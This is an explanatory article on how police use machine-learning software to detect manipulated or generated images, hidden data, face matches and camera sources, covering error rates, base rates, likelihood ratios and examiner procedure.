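# AI Analysis of Images and Video in Criminal Investigations: Errors, Evidence and Safeguards

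## What police ask of image software, and how its errors are counted

Police use software to answer questions about photographs and video that officers can't answer by looking. Manipulation detection tests whether someone edited an image or video after capture, or whether an AI model generated it. Steganalysis looks for data hidden inside an ordinary-looking file. Face search compares a face in a picture with a collection of known faces. Most of this software now relies on machine learning, meaning it learned its task from large sets of example images.

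Police use some of these tools far more often than others. Forces in England and Wales ran 252,798 face searches on stored images in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Cases involving manipulated media are rarer, or were until recently. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (MacDermott, 2026) surveyed 59 forensic and security practitioners, mostly British, during 2024. Of the 49 who answered a question about casework, 28 had never handled such a case.

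All of these tools make two kinds of error. They can 
produce a false positive, by flagging something genuine or clean or matching the wrong person, or a miss, by failing to flag the thing sought. Which error is worse, and whom it harms, depends on the task.

### Four tasks and the people who pay for mistakes

A detective who receives a shop owner's video of a theft may want to know whether anybody has edited it. Nearly every picture has gone through some processing, but not all processing changes what the picture shows. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes edits with different effects. Cropping, sharpening and compression change how a picture looks but not what it depicts. Erasing a banner or thinning out a crowd changes the impression an event makes, and swapping a face can make it appear that someone did something they never did. Software can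 therefore be correct when it flags a file as edited and still leave open whether the edit made the picture misleading.

If the software wrongly flags the shop owner's clip as fake, the victim loses the best evidence in the case. A suspect with a true video alibi could lose it the same way. If the software misses a forgery, a fabricated video may harm an innocent suspect, or a suspect's fake alibi may harm a victim. Biometric Update's *Policing deepfakes* advises police to expect such alibis. Police Chief Magazine's *Law Enforcement in the Era of Deepfakes* notes that edited photographs have appeared in court, though rarely, since photo-editing software became common. It also describes the "liar's dividend", the benefit a person gets by calling a real video fake when the public already half expects fakes. A detector's false positive would give that person an official-looking result to show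 a jury.

Recognising generated images is most urgent in child abuse investigations, where police need to know whether there is a child to find. If software misses a generated image, investigators may spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist, a worry that officials voiced in ABC News' *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading*. A false positive seems worse, because the unit moves a photograph of real abuse down the queue and the abuse goes on. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) adds that offenders use AI to alter pictures of real children, which can remove the details investigators use to identify and locate them. Labelling such a picture only as "AI" would mislead whoever is sorting the queue, because the picture still shows a real victim.

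Hiding data inside an ordinary-looking file is called steganography. *Cover-aware Steganalysis* (Bunzel, Steinebach and Liu, 2021) gives an example in which police suspect someone of illegally distributing information. On the suspect's computer they find thousands of images and some data-hiding programs, but no logs showing whether anyone used the programs. Phone apps can also hide data in images. *StegoAppDB* (2019), a test collection built using such apps, was created because casework images, unlike laboratory sets, come from many devices and have unknown processing. If detection software misses a hidden message, the message goes unread, which can harm the people it concerned. A false positive wastes an examiner's time at best and, Bunzel and colleagues warn, helps to convict an innocent person at worst. It is hard for a suspect to prove that a picture contains no message. Extracting the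 message would settle the dispute, but otherwise the software's finding remains unconfirmed.

In a face search, the probe image shows the face that police want to identify, and the gallery is the set of known faces. Software turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and scores how similar the probe's template is to each one in the gallery. A miss leaves an offender unidentified and a victim still waiting for the case to be solved. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) points out that a false match harms people whose photographs happen to be in the gallery, rather than the unknown person in the probe image.

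*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that a 38-year-old Florida father lost his freedom and $45,000, and that a court separated him from his daughter for a time. By June 2026, there had been more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

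### One phone video, from seizure to trial

Suppose officers investigating an assault seize a bystander's phone that holds a forty-second video of the attack. An examiner (a person trained to analyse images and give a forensic opinion) copies the phone's memory and computes the video file's hash, a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes. The examiner also starts a record of who handles the file, and none of these steps needs AI.

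The examiner may first use software when searching the rest of the phone, which may hold thousands of pictures. A program can sort them, pick out those that look generated, or scan for hidden data. The examiner then looks first at the pictures it flags.

Next, a detective cuts a still of the attacker's face from the video and submits it as a probe image. In Britain the gallery would be the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. The system lists the most similar faces, an operator checks them, and the result goes to the investigating officers. Both a trained user and an investigating officer must look at every potential match under the safeguards set out in the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*.

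If the search produces a name, the name is at this point an investigative lead, which directs further inquiry but which nobody offers as proof. A wrong lead does little harm if somebody checks it. The detective can ask where the named man was that evening, look for other cameras, or rule him out by showing that he was in another city.

In practice, things have gone wrong at the arrest, after the software has produced a lead but before a trial can test it. American police need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the crime, and some officers have treated the match as enough. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes wrongful arrests of this kind in Florida. A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail makes the same complaint about North Dakota police in a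 lawsuit, described in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026).

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky held in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a face match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio's complaint alleges that the department of the detective on the case allowed face recognition only as a source of leads. The ruling lets the lawsuit go ahead but does not decide whether the detective is liable.

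If the case reaches trial, the prosecution offers the phone video itself and must show that it is what the prosecution says it is, which is called legal authentication. The bystander who filmed it might simply testify to that. If the defence argues that somebody altered the footage, an examiner may run manipulation detection and report the result, perhaps as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the footage is edited than if it is not. The software's output is then evidence before the court, and the other side can attack the method behind it.

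If the same program had produced the same score weeks earlier, during the sorting of the phone, the score would have been a lead. The difference is in how people use the score and how closely they scrutinize it first. Gazis and colleagues recommend that in forensic work a detector's result be only one part of a package that also includes documented collection, hashing, logging and an assessment of the method's limits. Many practitioners have no such instructions, at least for manipulated media. Of MacDermott's 59 respondents, 42 had employers who had issued no guidance on it.

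### Scores, thresholds and rates

A detector's raw output is a score. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the picture is fake or that the faces match only if someone has calibrated the scores, which means checking them against known cases and adjusting them to fit. Scores from different products can't be compared directly, because a 0.9 from one face-search algorithm may be a much weaker match than a 0.9 from another.

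To get from a score to a flag, someone picks a threshold, the score above which the software reports a detection or a match. Three more numbers then describe what happens:

- **Recall** is the share of altered, generated or data-carrying items that the detector flags. In a face search it is the share of searches that find the right person when that person is in the gallery.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of genuine or clean items that the detector wrongly flags. In a face search it is the share of searches that return somebody when the right person is not in the gallery at all.
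- **The base rate** is how common the thing sought is among the items examined.

Software that detects fake images can have a low false-positive rate and still have poor recall. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested four AI models, all of which accept both text and pictures, on 200 authentic evidence images and 1,200 generated ones. The models were excellent at recognising the real images as real, but they kept missing the more sophisticated fakes. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference, and a program could score 86% on that collection simply by calling every image fake.

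Moving a detector's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The National Physical Laboratory measured this trade-off in the face-search algorithm used in the Police National Database. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not.

| Threshold | Recall | Misses (100% minus recall) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
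| 0.90 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 looks worthwhile, because it raises recall by over five percentage points and adds almost no false matches. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 looks like a very bad choice. Recall rises by less than one point, and at 0.70 nearly a third of searches for someone who isn't in the gallery return an innocent person. The test conditions were close to ideal, with volunteers, mostly good photographs, and a gallery roughly a hundredth the size of the real one. Searching with a blurred still from a phone video could change all of these figures.

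No row in that table is technically correct. Choosing one means deciding how many missed offenders to accept to avoid wrongly listing one person, and the people who decide usually feel the effects of only one of these errors. British police chiefs raised the database's threshold in 2024, after learning that false matches were unevenly distributed across sex, age and ethnicity. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* found that the share of searches producing a potential match then dropped from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. Both figures include wrong matches as well as right ones, so we can't tell from them how many useful leads were lost at the higher threshold.

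### The seized drive

People leave out the base rate more often than the other two numbers, and it can matter more. Bunzel and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation about a suspect's hard drive. The example below is a larger version of it.

A seized drive holds 10,000 images, of which ten carry hidden data (a base rate of 1 in 1,000) and 9,990 are clean. An examiner runs a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

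- True finds: 95% of 10 is 9.5, so 9 or 10 images.
- False alarms: 5% of 9,990 is 499.5, so about 500 images.
- Share of flags that are right: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 499.5) = 1.9%.

More than 98 of every 100 flags are wrong, even though the detector performed exactly as advertised. The drive held a thousand times more clean images than data-carrying ones, so the 5% of clean images that were wrongly flagged far outnumber the data-carrying images that were caught. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on this drive. False-positive rates can also be higher than 5%. Bunzel and colleagues cite a test in which StegExpose, a freely available tool, had a false-positive rate of 26% on its default settings.

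If recall stays at 95% but the false-positive rate falls to 1 in 10,000, the software still makes 9 or 10 true finds, with only about one false alarm (9,990 ÷ 10,000). Roughly 90% of flags are then correct (9.5 ÷ 10.5), and an examiner can look at all ten or eleven flagged images in a morning.

In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

share of flags that are right = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

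When the thing sought is rare, about half the flags are right when *f* equals *r* times *b*. For this drive, that is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,050. As a rule of thumb, the false-positive rate has to be well below the base rate for most flags to be right, so an examiner who doesn't know the base rate cannot tell how likely a flag is to be right.

Even the better detector can flag images on an innocent suspect's drive. Suppose the drive holds 10,000 images, all of them clean. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the examiner should expect one flag on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%. The software would therefore flag something on the computers of most innocent people with a photo collection this large. The detector's recall makes no difference here, because every flag on such a drive is false.

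A search for something rare can still produce mostly correct alerts if its false-positive rate is low enough. POST reports that in 2024–25 London's Metropolitan Police scanned crowds with live cameras and got 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were true. It gives a false-positive rate of 0.0003%, which makes sense only as a share of all the faces scanned and implies about 3.3 million of them. Wanted people were perhaps 1 in 1,600 of those faces, rarer than the data-carrying images on the drive, yet over 99% of alerts were correct. The same ten errors are 0.0003% of faces or 0.5% of alerts, so an error rate is clear only when its denominator is stated. Neither figure includes the wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert.

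Some people think a detector can supply evidence in court if its error rates have been properly measured. Others would use software only to generate leads and have a trained examiner decide. Still others would rely mainly on records of where a file came from and who has handled it, and some would ban or suspend certain uses.

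## The view that a tested detector can supply evidence

People who would accept a detector's output as evidence point out that all forensic methods produce errors, including ones that courts have relied on for decades. If a court excludes the output, it usually hears an examiner's opinion instead, and often nobody has measured how frequently examiners get such questions wrong. A laboratory can, however, run a detector on a thousand files whose history it knows, count the errors and tell the court the result.

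Forensic statisticians have made this argument for years. Reinders (2020) argues in *Statistical methods for digital image forensics* that objective methods should replace subjective ones that can introduce bias, and that juries should hear how strong a piece of evidence is. In a study of likelihood ratios for camera identification, Reinders, Guan and colleagues (2022) note that the US National Research Council had identified multimedia analysis in 2009 as a field that lacked a proper statistical foundation. The argument holds only if the error rates come from material like that in the case at hand. Most of the disagreement is about whether anyone can meet this condition.

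### The likelihood ratio

A detector that reports only "fake" or "real" hides the strength of its result, because a score just over the threshold and a score far above it produce the same word. Statisticians prefer to report a likelihood ratio. For manipulation detection, this is

likelihood ratio = P(result | altered) ÷ P(result | genuine)

Here P means "probability" and the vertical bar means "if". A ratio of 1 means the result is useless, since it was equally likely whether the image was altered or genuine. Ratios above 1 favour alteration and ratios below 1 favour a genuine image. Laboratories already use likelihood ratios for DNA and glass fragments.

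The ratio is not the probability that the image is fake. That probability also depends on how plausible a fake was before anybody ran the software, which statisticians express as prior odds. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of "altered" and the probability of "genuine" once the result is in, and dividing the first by the second leaves

odds after the result = likelihood ratio × prior odds

An examiner can measure the likelihood ratio, but the prior odds depend on witnesses, motive and everything else in the case, so they are for the judge or jury to assess. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes this as a separation between modelling and decision-making. An examiner who tells a jury that a ratio of 100 means a 99% chance of forgery has assumed, without saying so, that the prior odds were even.

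The two propositions that the ratio compares must also be the ones in dispute. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026), a practising voice examiner assessed four recordings made entirely with a commercial voice-cloning service. Two of them received ratios of 15 and 33 in favour of the same speaker, and the examiner did not warn that they might be synthetic. The ratio compared "same speaker" with "different speaker", so a good clone should score well on it.

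### Turning a score into a ratio

Calibration converts a detector's raw score into a likelihood ratio. Suppose a disputed photograph scores 0.90. The laboratory runs the same detector on 1,000 images known to be altered and 1,000 known to be genuine. If 60 of the altered images and three of the genuine ones score between 0.89 and 0.91, the photograph's likelihood ratio is about 60 ÷ 3, or 20.

If the genuine images had been blurry stills from shop cameras, and 30 of them had landed in the band, the ratio would be 2. The same detector would then provide only a tenth as much evidence about the same disputed photograph.

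Counts in a narrow band are usually too small to trust, so statisticians fit a curve to all the scores. A simple version assumes that the logarithm of the ratio follows a straight line, *a* × *s* + *b*, where *s* is the score and the reference images determine *a* and *b*. If *a* is positive, a higher score always gives a higher ratio. A more flexible method smooths the two sets of scores separately and divides one curve by the other, but it can produce ranges where a higher score gives a lower ratio, which would be awkward to explain in court.

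*Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014), which deals with voice comparison, takes its reference scores from pairs of recordings "deemed similar" to those in the trial. Calibration therefore depends on the type of case as well as the product, so a vendor can't calibrate it once for every customer.

A detector's calibration also goes out of date. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) reports that image detectors' likelihood ratios become consistently distorted as generators change. Correcting the output with a single number, without retraining the detector, improved results considerably. This works when the detector still scores fakes higher than real pictures but draws the line between them in the wrong place. If fakes from a new generator get the same scores as real photographs, no correction can separate them, and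 a properly calibrated ratio would be close to 1.

### What one flag is worth

In real tests, these ratios can be modest. For *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026), investigators tried several free tools, including the AI classifier FaceOnLive. It flagged 63 of 90 fakes (a recall of 70%) and 5 of 60 genuine images (a false-positive rate of about 8%).

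likelihood ratio of a flag = 0.70 ÷ 0.083 = 8.4

(Rounding the false-positive rate to 8% gives 8.75.) If the other evidence puts the odds of a fake at 1 to 100, a flag raises them to 8.4 to 100, which is a probability of 8.4 ÷ 108.4, or about 8%. If the odds had been even, because a credible witness said the scene never happened, the same flag would have raised the probability to 89%.

When FaceOnLive doesn't flag an image, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.917, or about a third, which is weak support for the image being genuine.

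Supporters of this view are happy for a court to hear weak evidence of forgery, such as a result that leaves a 92% chance that the picture is real, provided that the examiner describes it as weak. They should worry about whether the ratio of 8.4 is right, because it rests on only five mistakes among 60 genuine images. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 18%, so the ratio could be as high as 19 or as low as 4.

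The source of the fake matters even more. This table uses the same false-positive rate throughout and changes only the assumed source.

| Assumed source of the fake | Images flagged | Ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models, scenes | 20 of 20 | 12 |
| Diffusion models, faces | 17 of 20 | 10 |
| StarGAN2, an older face-editing model | 5 of 10 | 6 |
| HeyGen, a commercial avatar service | 0 of 10 | 0 |

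The zero is not exact, because a tool that catches a quarter of HeyGen's images could still miss ten in a row by chance. But if HeyGen is the suspected source, a flag from FaceOnLive does not support that suspicion. A clean result doesn't help either. Its ratio is about 1.1, so the tool would probably label a false alibi picture made with HeyGen as real.

The 70% recall is therefore an average over whatever fakes happened to be in the collection:

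P(flag | fake) = sum over all generators of P(flag | generator) × P(generator | fake)

A laboratory can measure the first factor by making fakes with each generator. The second, each generator's share of the fakes that reach the police, is much harder to find out. If HeyGen had supplied half the fakes in this test instead of a ninth, recall would have been 39% and the ratio under 5. *Can You Trust What You See?* also found that whether people or AI models could spot a fake at all depended largely on which of six generators had made it.

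The strength of a detector's flag as evidence also depends on the kind of genuine images it is used on. In spring 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave five other detectors 15 authentic photographs from the war between the US and Iran. Overall, the tools labelled the photographs AI-generated 13% of the time, and the worst was wrong about six of the 15. If FaceOnLive also had a 13% false-positive rate on war photographs, it would be about five times as likely to flag an AI-generated one as a genuine one.

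### Matching a photograph to a camera

Camera identification has a longer history in criminal cases, and statisticians have worked out likelihood ratios for it in more detail. Each pixel in an image sensor reads slightly too bright or too dark, by a small percentage that stays constant over time. The pattern of these errors, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), differs from one sensor to the next. If police find an abuse photograph online and seize a suspect's phone, an examiner can use this pattern to test whether that phone took the photograph.

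The examiner first needs some pictures known to come from the phone, often 20 or more. A filter removes the noise from each one, and subtracting the cleaned picture from the original leaves a noise residual. The examiner then combines the residuals, pixel by pixel:

fingerprint = sum of (residual × image) ÷ sum of (image²)

The formula gives bright areas more weight because the sensor's errors grow in proportion to the light. Random noise and leftover scene detail mostly cancel out over many pictures, while the fixed pattern builds up.

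Next the examiner extracts the residual from the disputed photograph and measures how well it correlates with the fingerprint. To judge whether the correlation is unusual, the software slides one pattern across the other and compares the correlation at the best alignment with the average at all the others. The resulting score is called the peak-to-correlation energy, and by convention a score above 60 counts as a match. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, cite tests in which fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons with the wrong camera passed that threshold. They also cite a 2011 federal case in Alabama in which the method was used, and note that the Netherlands Forensic Institute supplies software for it.

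Reinders and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no threshold with a likelihood ratio. A full ratio would need a statistical model of entire noise patterns, which nobody has managed to build for more than two candidate cameras. They instead used a score-based ratio, which compares how probable a single similarity score is if the image came from the camera in question with how probable it is if the image came from another. They made fingerprints for 48 devices of 26 models, using 80 images per device, and then compared 960 further images with every device.

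Scores for "the same camera" came from the suspect device's pictures. Scores for "a different camera" could be obtained in three ways, and the choice affected how often the likelihood ratio supported the wrong conclusion.

| Scores for "a different camera" compare | Wrongly favoured the prosecution | Wrongly favoured the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of other devices (general match) | 4.7% | 1.5% |
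| The suspect's device with other devices' images (source-anchored) | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| The disputed image with other devices (trace-anchored) | 2.7% | 0.5% |

The trace-anchored method did best, though it still favoured the prosecution in about 1,200 of 45,120 comparisons with the wrong device. Error rates also varied widely between device models. For images from an iPad Pro, the general-match ratio wrongly favoured the prosecution 18% of the time and the trace-anchored ratio 4.5%. For images from a Sony camera, the trace-anchored ratio wrongly favoured the defence a fifth of the time, while the other two methods never did. In *Evaluating Reference Sets for Score-Based Likelihood Ratios for Camera Device Identification*, Reinders and Ommen (2022) then examined whether the reference set matters when the disputed picture comes from a phone of the same model as the suspect's, which is probably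 the hardest case for a defendant.

When the image and the device did match, 61.5% of the trace-anchored ratios were infinite, which should concern a court. An infinite ratio would amount to certainty, whatever the other evidence showed, and a comparison with 47 other devices can't justify that. Reinders and colleagues attribute the infinite ratios to the curve-fitting, which gave a probability of zero to scores far from any in the reference set. The test was also easier than casework. It used unprocessed sensor data cropped to a small square, and the device that took the picture was always in the collection.

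### False matches from modern phones

Modern phones process pictures far more than older cameras did. They merge exposures, combine neighbouring pixels and blur backgrounds, which can leave the same faint pattern in pictures from different phones. Iuliani and colleagues collected more than 33,000 Flickr pictures from 45 phone models and 25 camera models, then compared pictures with the fingerprints of other people's devices of the same model.

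At the usual threshold of 60, most iPhones produced almost no false matches, but the iPhone 11 Pro had a false-match rate of 8.5%. The Samsung Galaxy S10 reached 18% and the Huawei P20 Pro nearly 29%. The Fujifilm X-T30 camera had the highest rate, 99%, and serial numbers in its files confirmed that the pictures came from different cameras. Even testing the right model was not always enough, because the Huawei Mate 20 Pro had a rate of 27% at one resolution and zero at another.

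Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because wrong devices often scored higher than the right device typically did. Knowing what causes the false matches can help. Most of the false iPhone matches involved portrait mode, which blurs the background artificially. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) found diagonal patterns behind false matches in several Samsung models and showed that raw images, saved before the phone processes them, avoid the problem. However, most people don't save raw images.

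The most recent test covers phones released in 2025. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 phones made by Apple, Google and Samsung. It used a separate threshold for each group of phones with the same model and software, set so that 5% of wrong phones would match. For Google's Pixel 10 Pro, the threshold had to be above 2,600 rather than 60. On the iPhone 17 Pro Max with one version of its software, the standard method recognised the right phone only 11.2% of the time. A match there has a likelihood ratio of about 2 (11.2 ÷ 5), so it would be of little use to a jury.

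Loison and colleagues then subtracted the average score that the same picture got against other phones with the same model and software, which removes much of the pattern that the phones share. Recall on those iPhones rose to 94% and the ratio to about 19. Gains on the other brands were smaller, such as from 51% to 60% for the Pixel 10 Pro. The individual fingerprint therefore seems to survive in modern pictures, but the method isn't ready for casework because no group had more than six phones and the calculation assumes that the right phone is among the candidates.

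Testing exposed this problem, which supports the case for more testing. However, the earlier rate of under 1 in 1,000 also came from testing. It was accurate for the devices in use at the time, but police and courts kept using the method after manufacturers had changed how phones make pictures.

### NIST's evaluation programme

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement standards agency, wants to make this kind of testing routine. *America's AI Action Plan*, a federal strategy document, recommended that NIST consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline and a voluntary forensic benchmark. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, updated in August 2026, sets out a plan to train examiners to test software themselves.

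An examiner would first choose the question the software has to answer, such as whether an image is authentic, whether a face was swapped, which region was changed, where the file came from or what sequence of edits produced it. A detector that passes a test on one of these questions would need a separate test for the others.

NIST wants the test files to resemble casework, including poor surveillance footage and media that social networks have compressed. It also wants detectors trained on older fakes and then tested on both older and newer ones, because examiners face that situation whenever a new generator appears. Examiners would retest a tool after every software update and periodically reassess it against new kinds of fakes, though NIST sets no fixed interval. A planned "challenge kit" would give them sample files, scoring software and a technical guide to practise with.

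The main measure is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine image. It helps in choosing between products, but it depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector with badly miscalibrated scores could still get a perfect mark. A court would therefore still need the error rates at the threshold the examiner used, or a calibrated ratio.

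The published results are preliminary. In *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, a set of slides about the programme, Guan, Zhang and Horan (2024) compared two unnamed detectors trained on older fakes. One performed poorly on fakes from newer generators and the other performed well. The researchers also tested the effects of blur, noise and compression, and described performance on such processed images as still uncertain. A related NIST project, *GenAI*, is building a harder image test from synthetic faces, face swaps and pictures altered to fool detectors. In *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)*, Lee, Yates and colleagues (2020) reported a ranking of systems from 25 teams in a 2018 NIST challenge. None of this work gives an examiner an error rate to quote for a current commercial detector.

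Until that changes, forensic units have to collect the test files and measure the error rates themselves, which is hard for the many units that have no guidance on manipulated media.

### When no reference set fits

The main objection is that the condition about similar material can't be met when it matters most. An examiner who knew which program made a picture wouldn't need a detector. With a disputed file, the generator, the edits and the apps the file has passed through are usually unknown. Any reference set is a guess about these things, and the FaceOnLive figures show that different guesses can move the ratio from 12 to nothing.

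Supporters reply that the examiner should then report the result as inconclusive. Malinka and colleagues set out a procedure for voice recordings that would suit images just as well. The laboratory first checks whether the file falls within the conditions under which the detector was validated. If it doesn't, the laboratory makes genuine and synthetic samples that approximate the case, then tests and calibrates the detector on them. If it can't make representative samples, it reports no conclusion about the file's origin, however high the raw score.

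An examiner can also treat weak ratios as inconclusive. For camera matching, Reinders and colleagues suggest studying a zone that favours the defence, in which ratios between 1 and some higher limit would not count for the prosecution. With a limit of 10, FaceOnLive's flag at 8.4 would not count. This is harder to apply to manipulation detection, because either side may benefit if the picture is fake. Ignoring weak signs of forgery protects a defendant whose alibi is a video but hurts one who says the prosecution's video is fabricated.

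I think the reply is right in principle, but it gives up a good deal.

Unknown sources are common, so a careful laboratory might have to return "inconclusive" in a large share of disputed cases. Inconclusive results can also make a method look more accurate than it is. Reinders notes that adding an inconclusive class lowers the error rates for camera matching, and one reason is that the hard comparisons are no longer counted. A laboratory that reports a 1% error rate should also report how many files it declined to judge.

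The safeguard works only if the examiner realises that a file is outside the tested conditions, and the software may not indicate this. Rettinger and colleagues found that the classifiers could miss a fake while their confidence scores stayed high.

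## The view that software should give leads and an examiner should decide

When a detector misses a fake but reports high confidence, investigators have no way to notice the mistake because the score comes without reasons. Some forensic practitioners conclude that software should only choose which files an examiner looks at. The examiner should then decide whether a picture is authentic, record why, and answer questions about it in court.

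Police need software to choose which files an examiner should look at because there are too many to view. One person would need about 278 hours to view 500,000 seized pictures for two seconds each, and two seconds is too short to examine a picture properly.

The argument for leaving the decision to an examiner is that an examiner can give reasons that others can test. Suppose a detector scores a disputed photograph at 0.93 for "altered". A defence lawyer can ask how often the detector is wrong, but not much else. If an examiner reports that the light on one man's face comes from the wrong side, the lawyer can ask whether a second lamp would explain it, and another expert can check. For this reason van Lierop, Najdenkoska and colleagues (2026), in *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025*, call explainability vital if experts are to rely on detectors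 in court. INTERPOL's *False Facades*, a guideline for police, describes current detectors as often inaccurate, inconsistent and opaque. It offers manual techniques that examiners can apply after software has picked out suspect files.

Some developers are trying to build software that shows the reasons for its results. A forensic expert witness helped to design *ProtoExplorer* (2023), which lets an examiner inspect the typical examples that a deepfake detector relies on. But both software and people can give convincing explanations for wrong answers.

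### How an examiner authenticates a picture

The main American guidance is *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), now in version 2.0, from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE). The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published its own manual in 2021. *How To Do Context Analysis of Digital Images in Amped Authenticate* sets out the manual's stages. It was written by Fontani, forensics director at the company that sells the software. SWGDE and ENFSI both expect an examiner to study the file as well as the picture it contains.

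A case manager may first reword the police request to remove anything the examiner doesn't need to know, such as a suspect's criminal record. The request can still include details about the suspected tampering, such as who had access to the picture and whether they had the skill, time and software to alter it. The examiner then turns the request into rival propositions, such as "the image is authentic" and "the image is not authentic". SWGDE recommends examining a series of pictures or a video, because a skilled person can alter a single still in ways that a trained examiner may miss. The examiner works on a copy of the file the police supplied. A matching hash proves that the two are identical, but not that the scene is real.

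The examiner next checks the file's structure and its metadata, the information stored with the picture about the camera, date, place and software. Some contradictions are easy to find. Fontani describes a photograph dated March 2017 whose metadata list the camera as an iPhone 11 Pro, which Apple did not release until 2019. Anyone can change metadata with simple tools and leave almost no trace, so examiners also check them against outside facts. In one example, the phone's clock put a daylight picture of Florence at 18:56, after sunset. The GPS time, corrected for the time zone, was 16:56, which fitted the sun and the shadows. The phone's clock may have been wrong, so the mismatch was a reason to investigate but did not prove tampering.

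Compression can reveal more of the file's history. JPEG, the most common photo format, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores an approximation of each. A list of numbers called a quantisation table controls how much detail each block loses, and Apple uses its own tables. If a JPEG supposedly straight from an iPhone has a different table, another program has probably saved it again. Messaging apps do this routinely, so a different table is weak evidence of deception. A difference in compression within one picture is more suspicious. In a worked example from SWGDE, most of the images show no sign of lossy compression, but part of one has the 8-by-8 block pattern. Someone may have pasted that part in from another file.

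The examiner can also compare sensor noise. In another SWGDE example, an analyst takes new pictures with two seized phones, compares their noise patterns with those in the disputed images, and attributes the images to one of the phones. The analyst does not compare other phones of the same model. In some recent models, different phones have noise patterns similar enough to cause false matches, so an examiner who followed the example exactly could attribute the images to the wrong phone.

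Then the examiner studies what the picture shows. In the image with the odd block pattern, the suspect part is also lit from a different direction, is out of scale with its surroundings and has a different depth of field (the range of distances in focus). The metadata contain no trace of editing software, so an analyst who had studied only the file might have passed the image as genuine. Examiners also look at hair, skin creases and the places where people touch objects, which image generators have often got wrong. SWGDE accepts that a generator could in theory produce a single frame of a person that no human would recognise as artificial. As generators improve, normal-looking fingers become weaker evidence that an image is genuine.

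Comparing a disputed file with files from the same phone model, preferably running the same software, helps the examiner decide whether an oddity matters. Fontani made such a comparison and found that the disputed file contained an extra image that the reference files lacked. It was a depth map, which that model of iPhone makes with its infrared camera. A program might correctly have flagged the file as unusual, but an examiner had to find the innocent explanation.

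If the examiner finds alterations, they can conclude that the picture is not authentic. If not, SWGDE allows the examiner to say that manipulation is unlikely, but not to rule it out. The report should state how strong the opinion is and avoid numerical probabilities that research does not support. A second person with comparable training then reviews the result independently. ENFSI has a separate guideline for evaluative reports, which are used to show a court how strongly the findings support one proposition over another. Slides on NIST's website show that the ENFSI guideline uses likelihood ratios for this.

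These steps make an opinion easier to challenge, but they don't show how often such opinions are right. SWGDE describes the examination as subjective, especially the part that deals with the scene. It gives no error rate for the examination, so it doesn't answer the complaint that nobody counts examiners' mistakes.

### Who would do the examining

Putting this view into practice requires enough trained examiners. MacDermott's practitioner survey gives some idea of how prepared examiners are, though only 13 of its 59 respondents worked in law enforcement or government, and four more were digital forensic consultants. The largest group, 17 people, taught at universities. MacDermott recruited through conferences, social media and word of mouth, so the sample does not represent police laboratories. The survey's dates are also uncertain, because the paper gives March to October 2024 but describes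 recruiting at events in 2025.

Most of the 59 respondents rarely or never came across deepfakes at work. Sixteen never did, nine almost never did and seven seldom did, while 22 did occasionally and only five did often or almost always. People who see few fakes get little practice at recognising them, and only 13 respondents felt confident that they could. When MacDermott asked whether they could spot a deepfake without an industry-standard tool, 11 said they could, 11 said they couldn't and 36 weren't sure.

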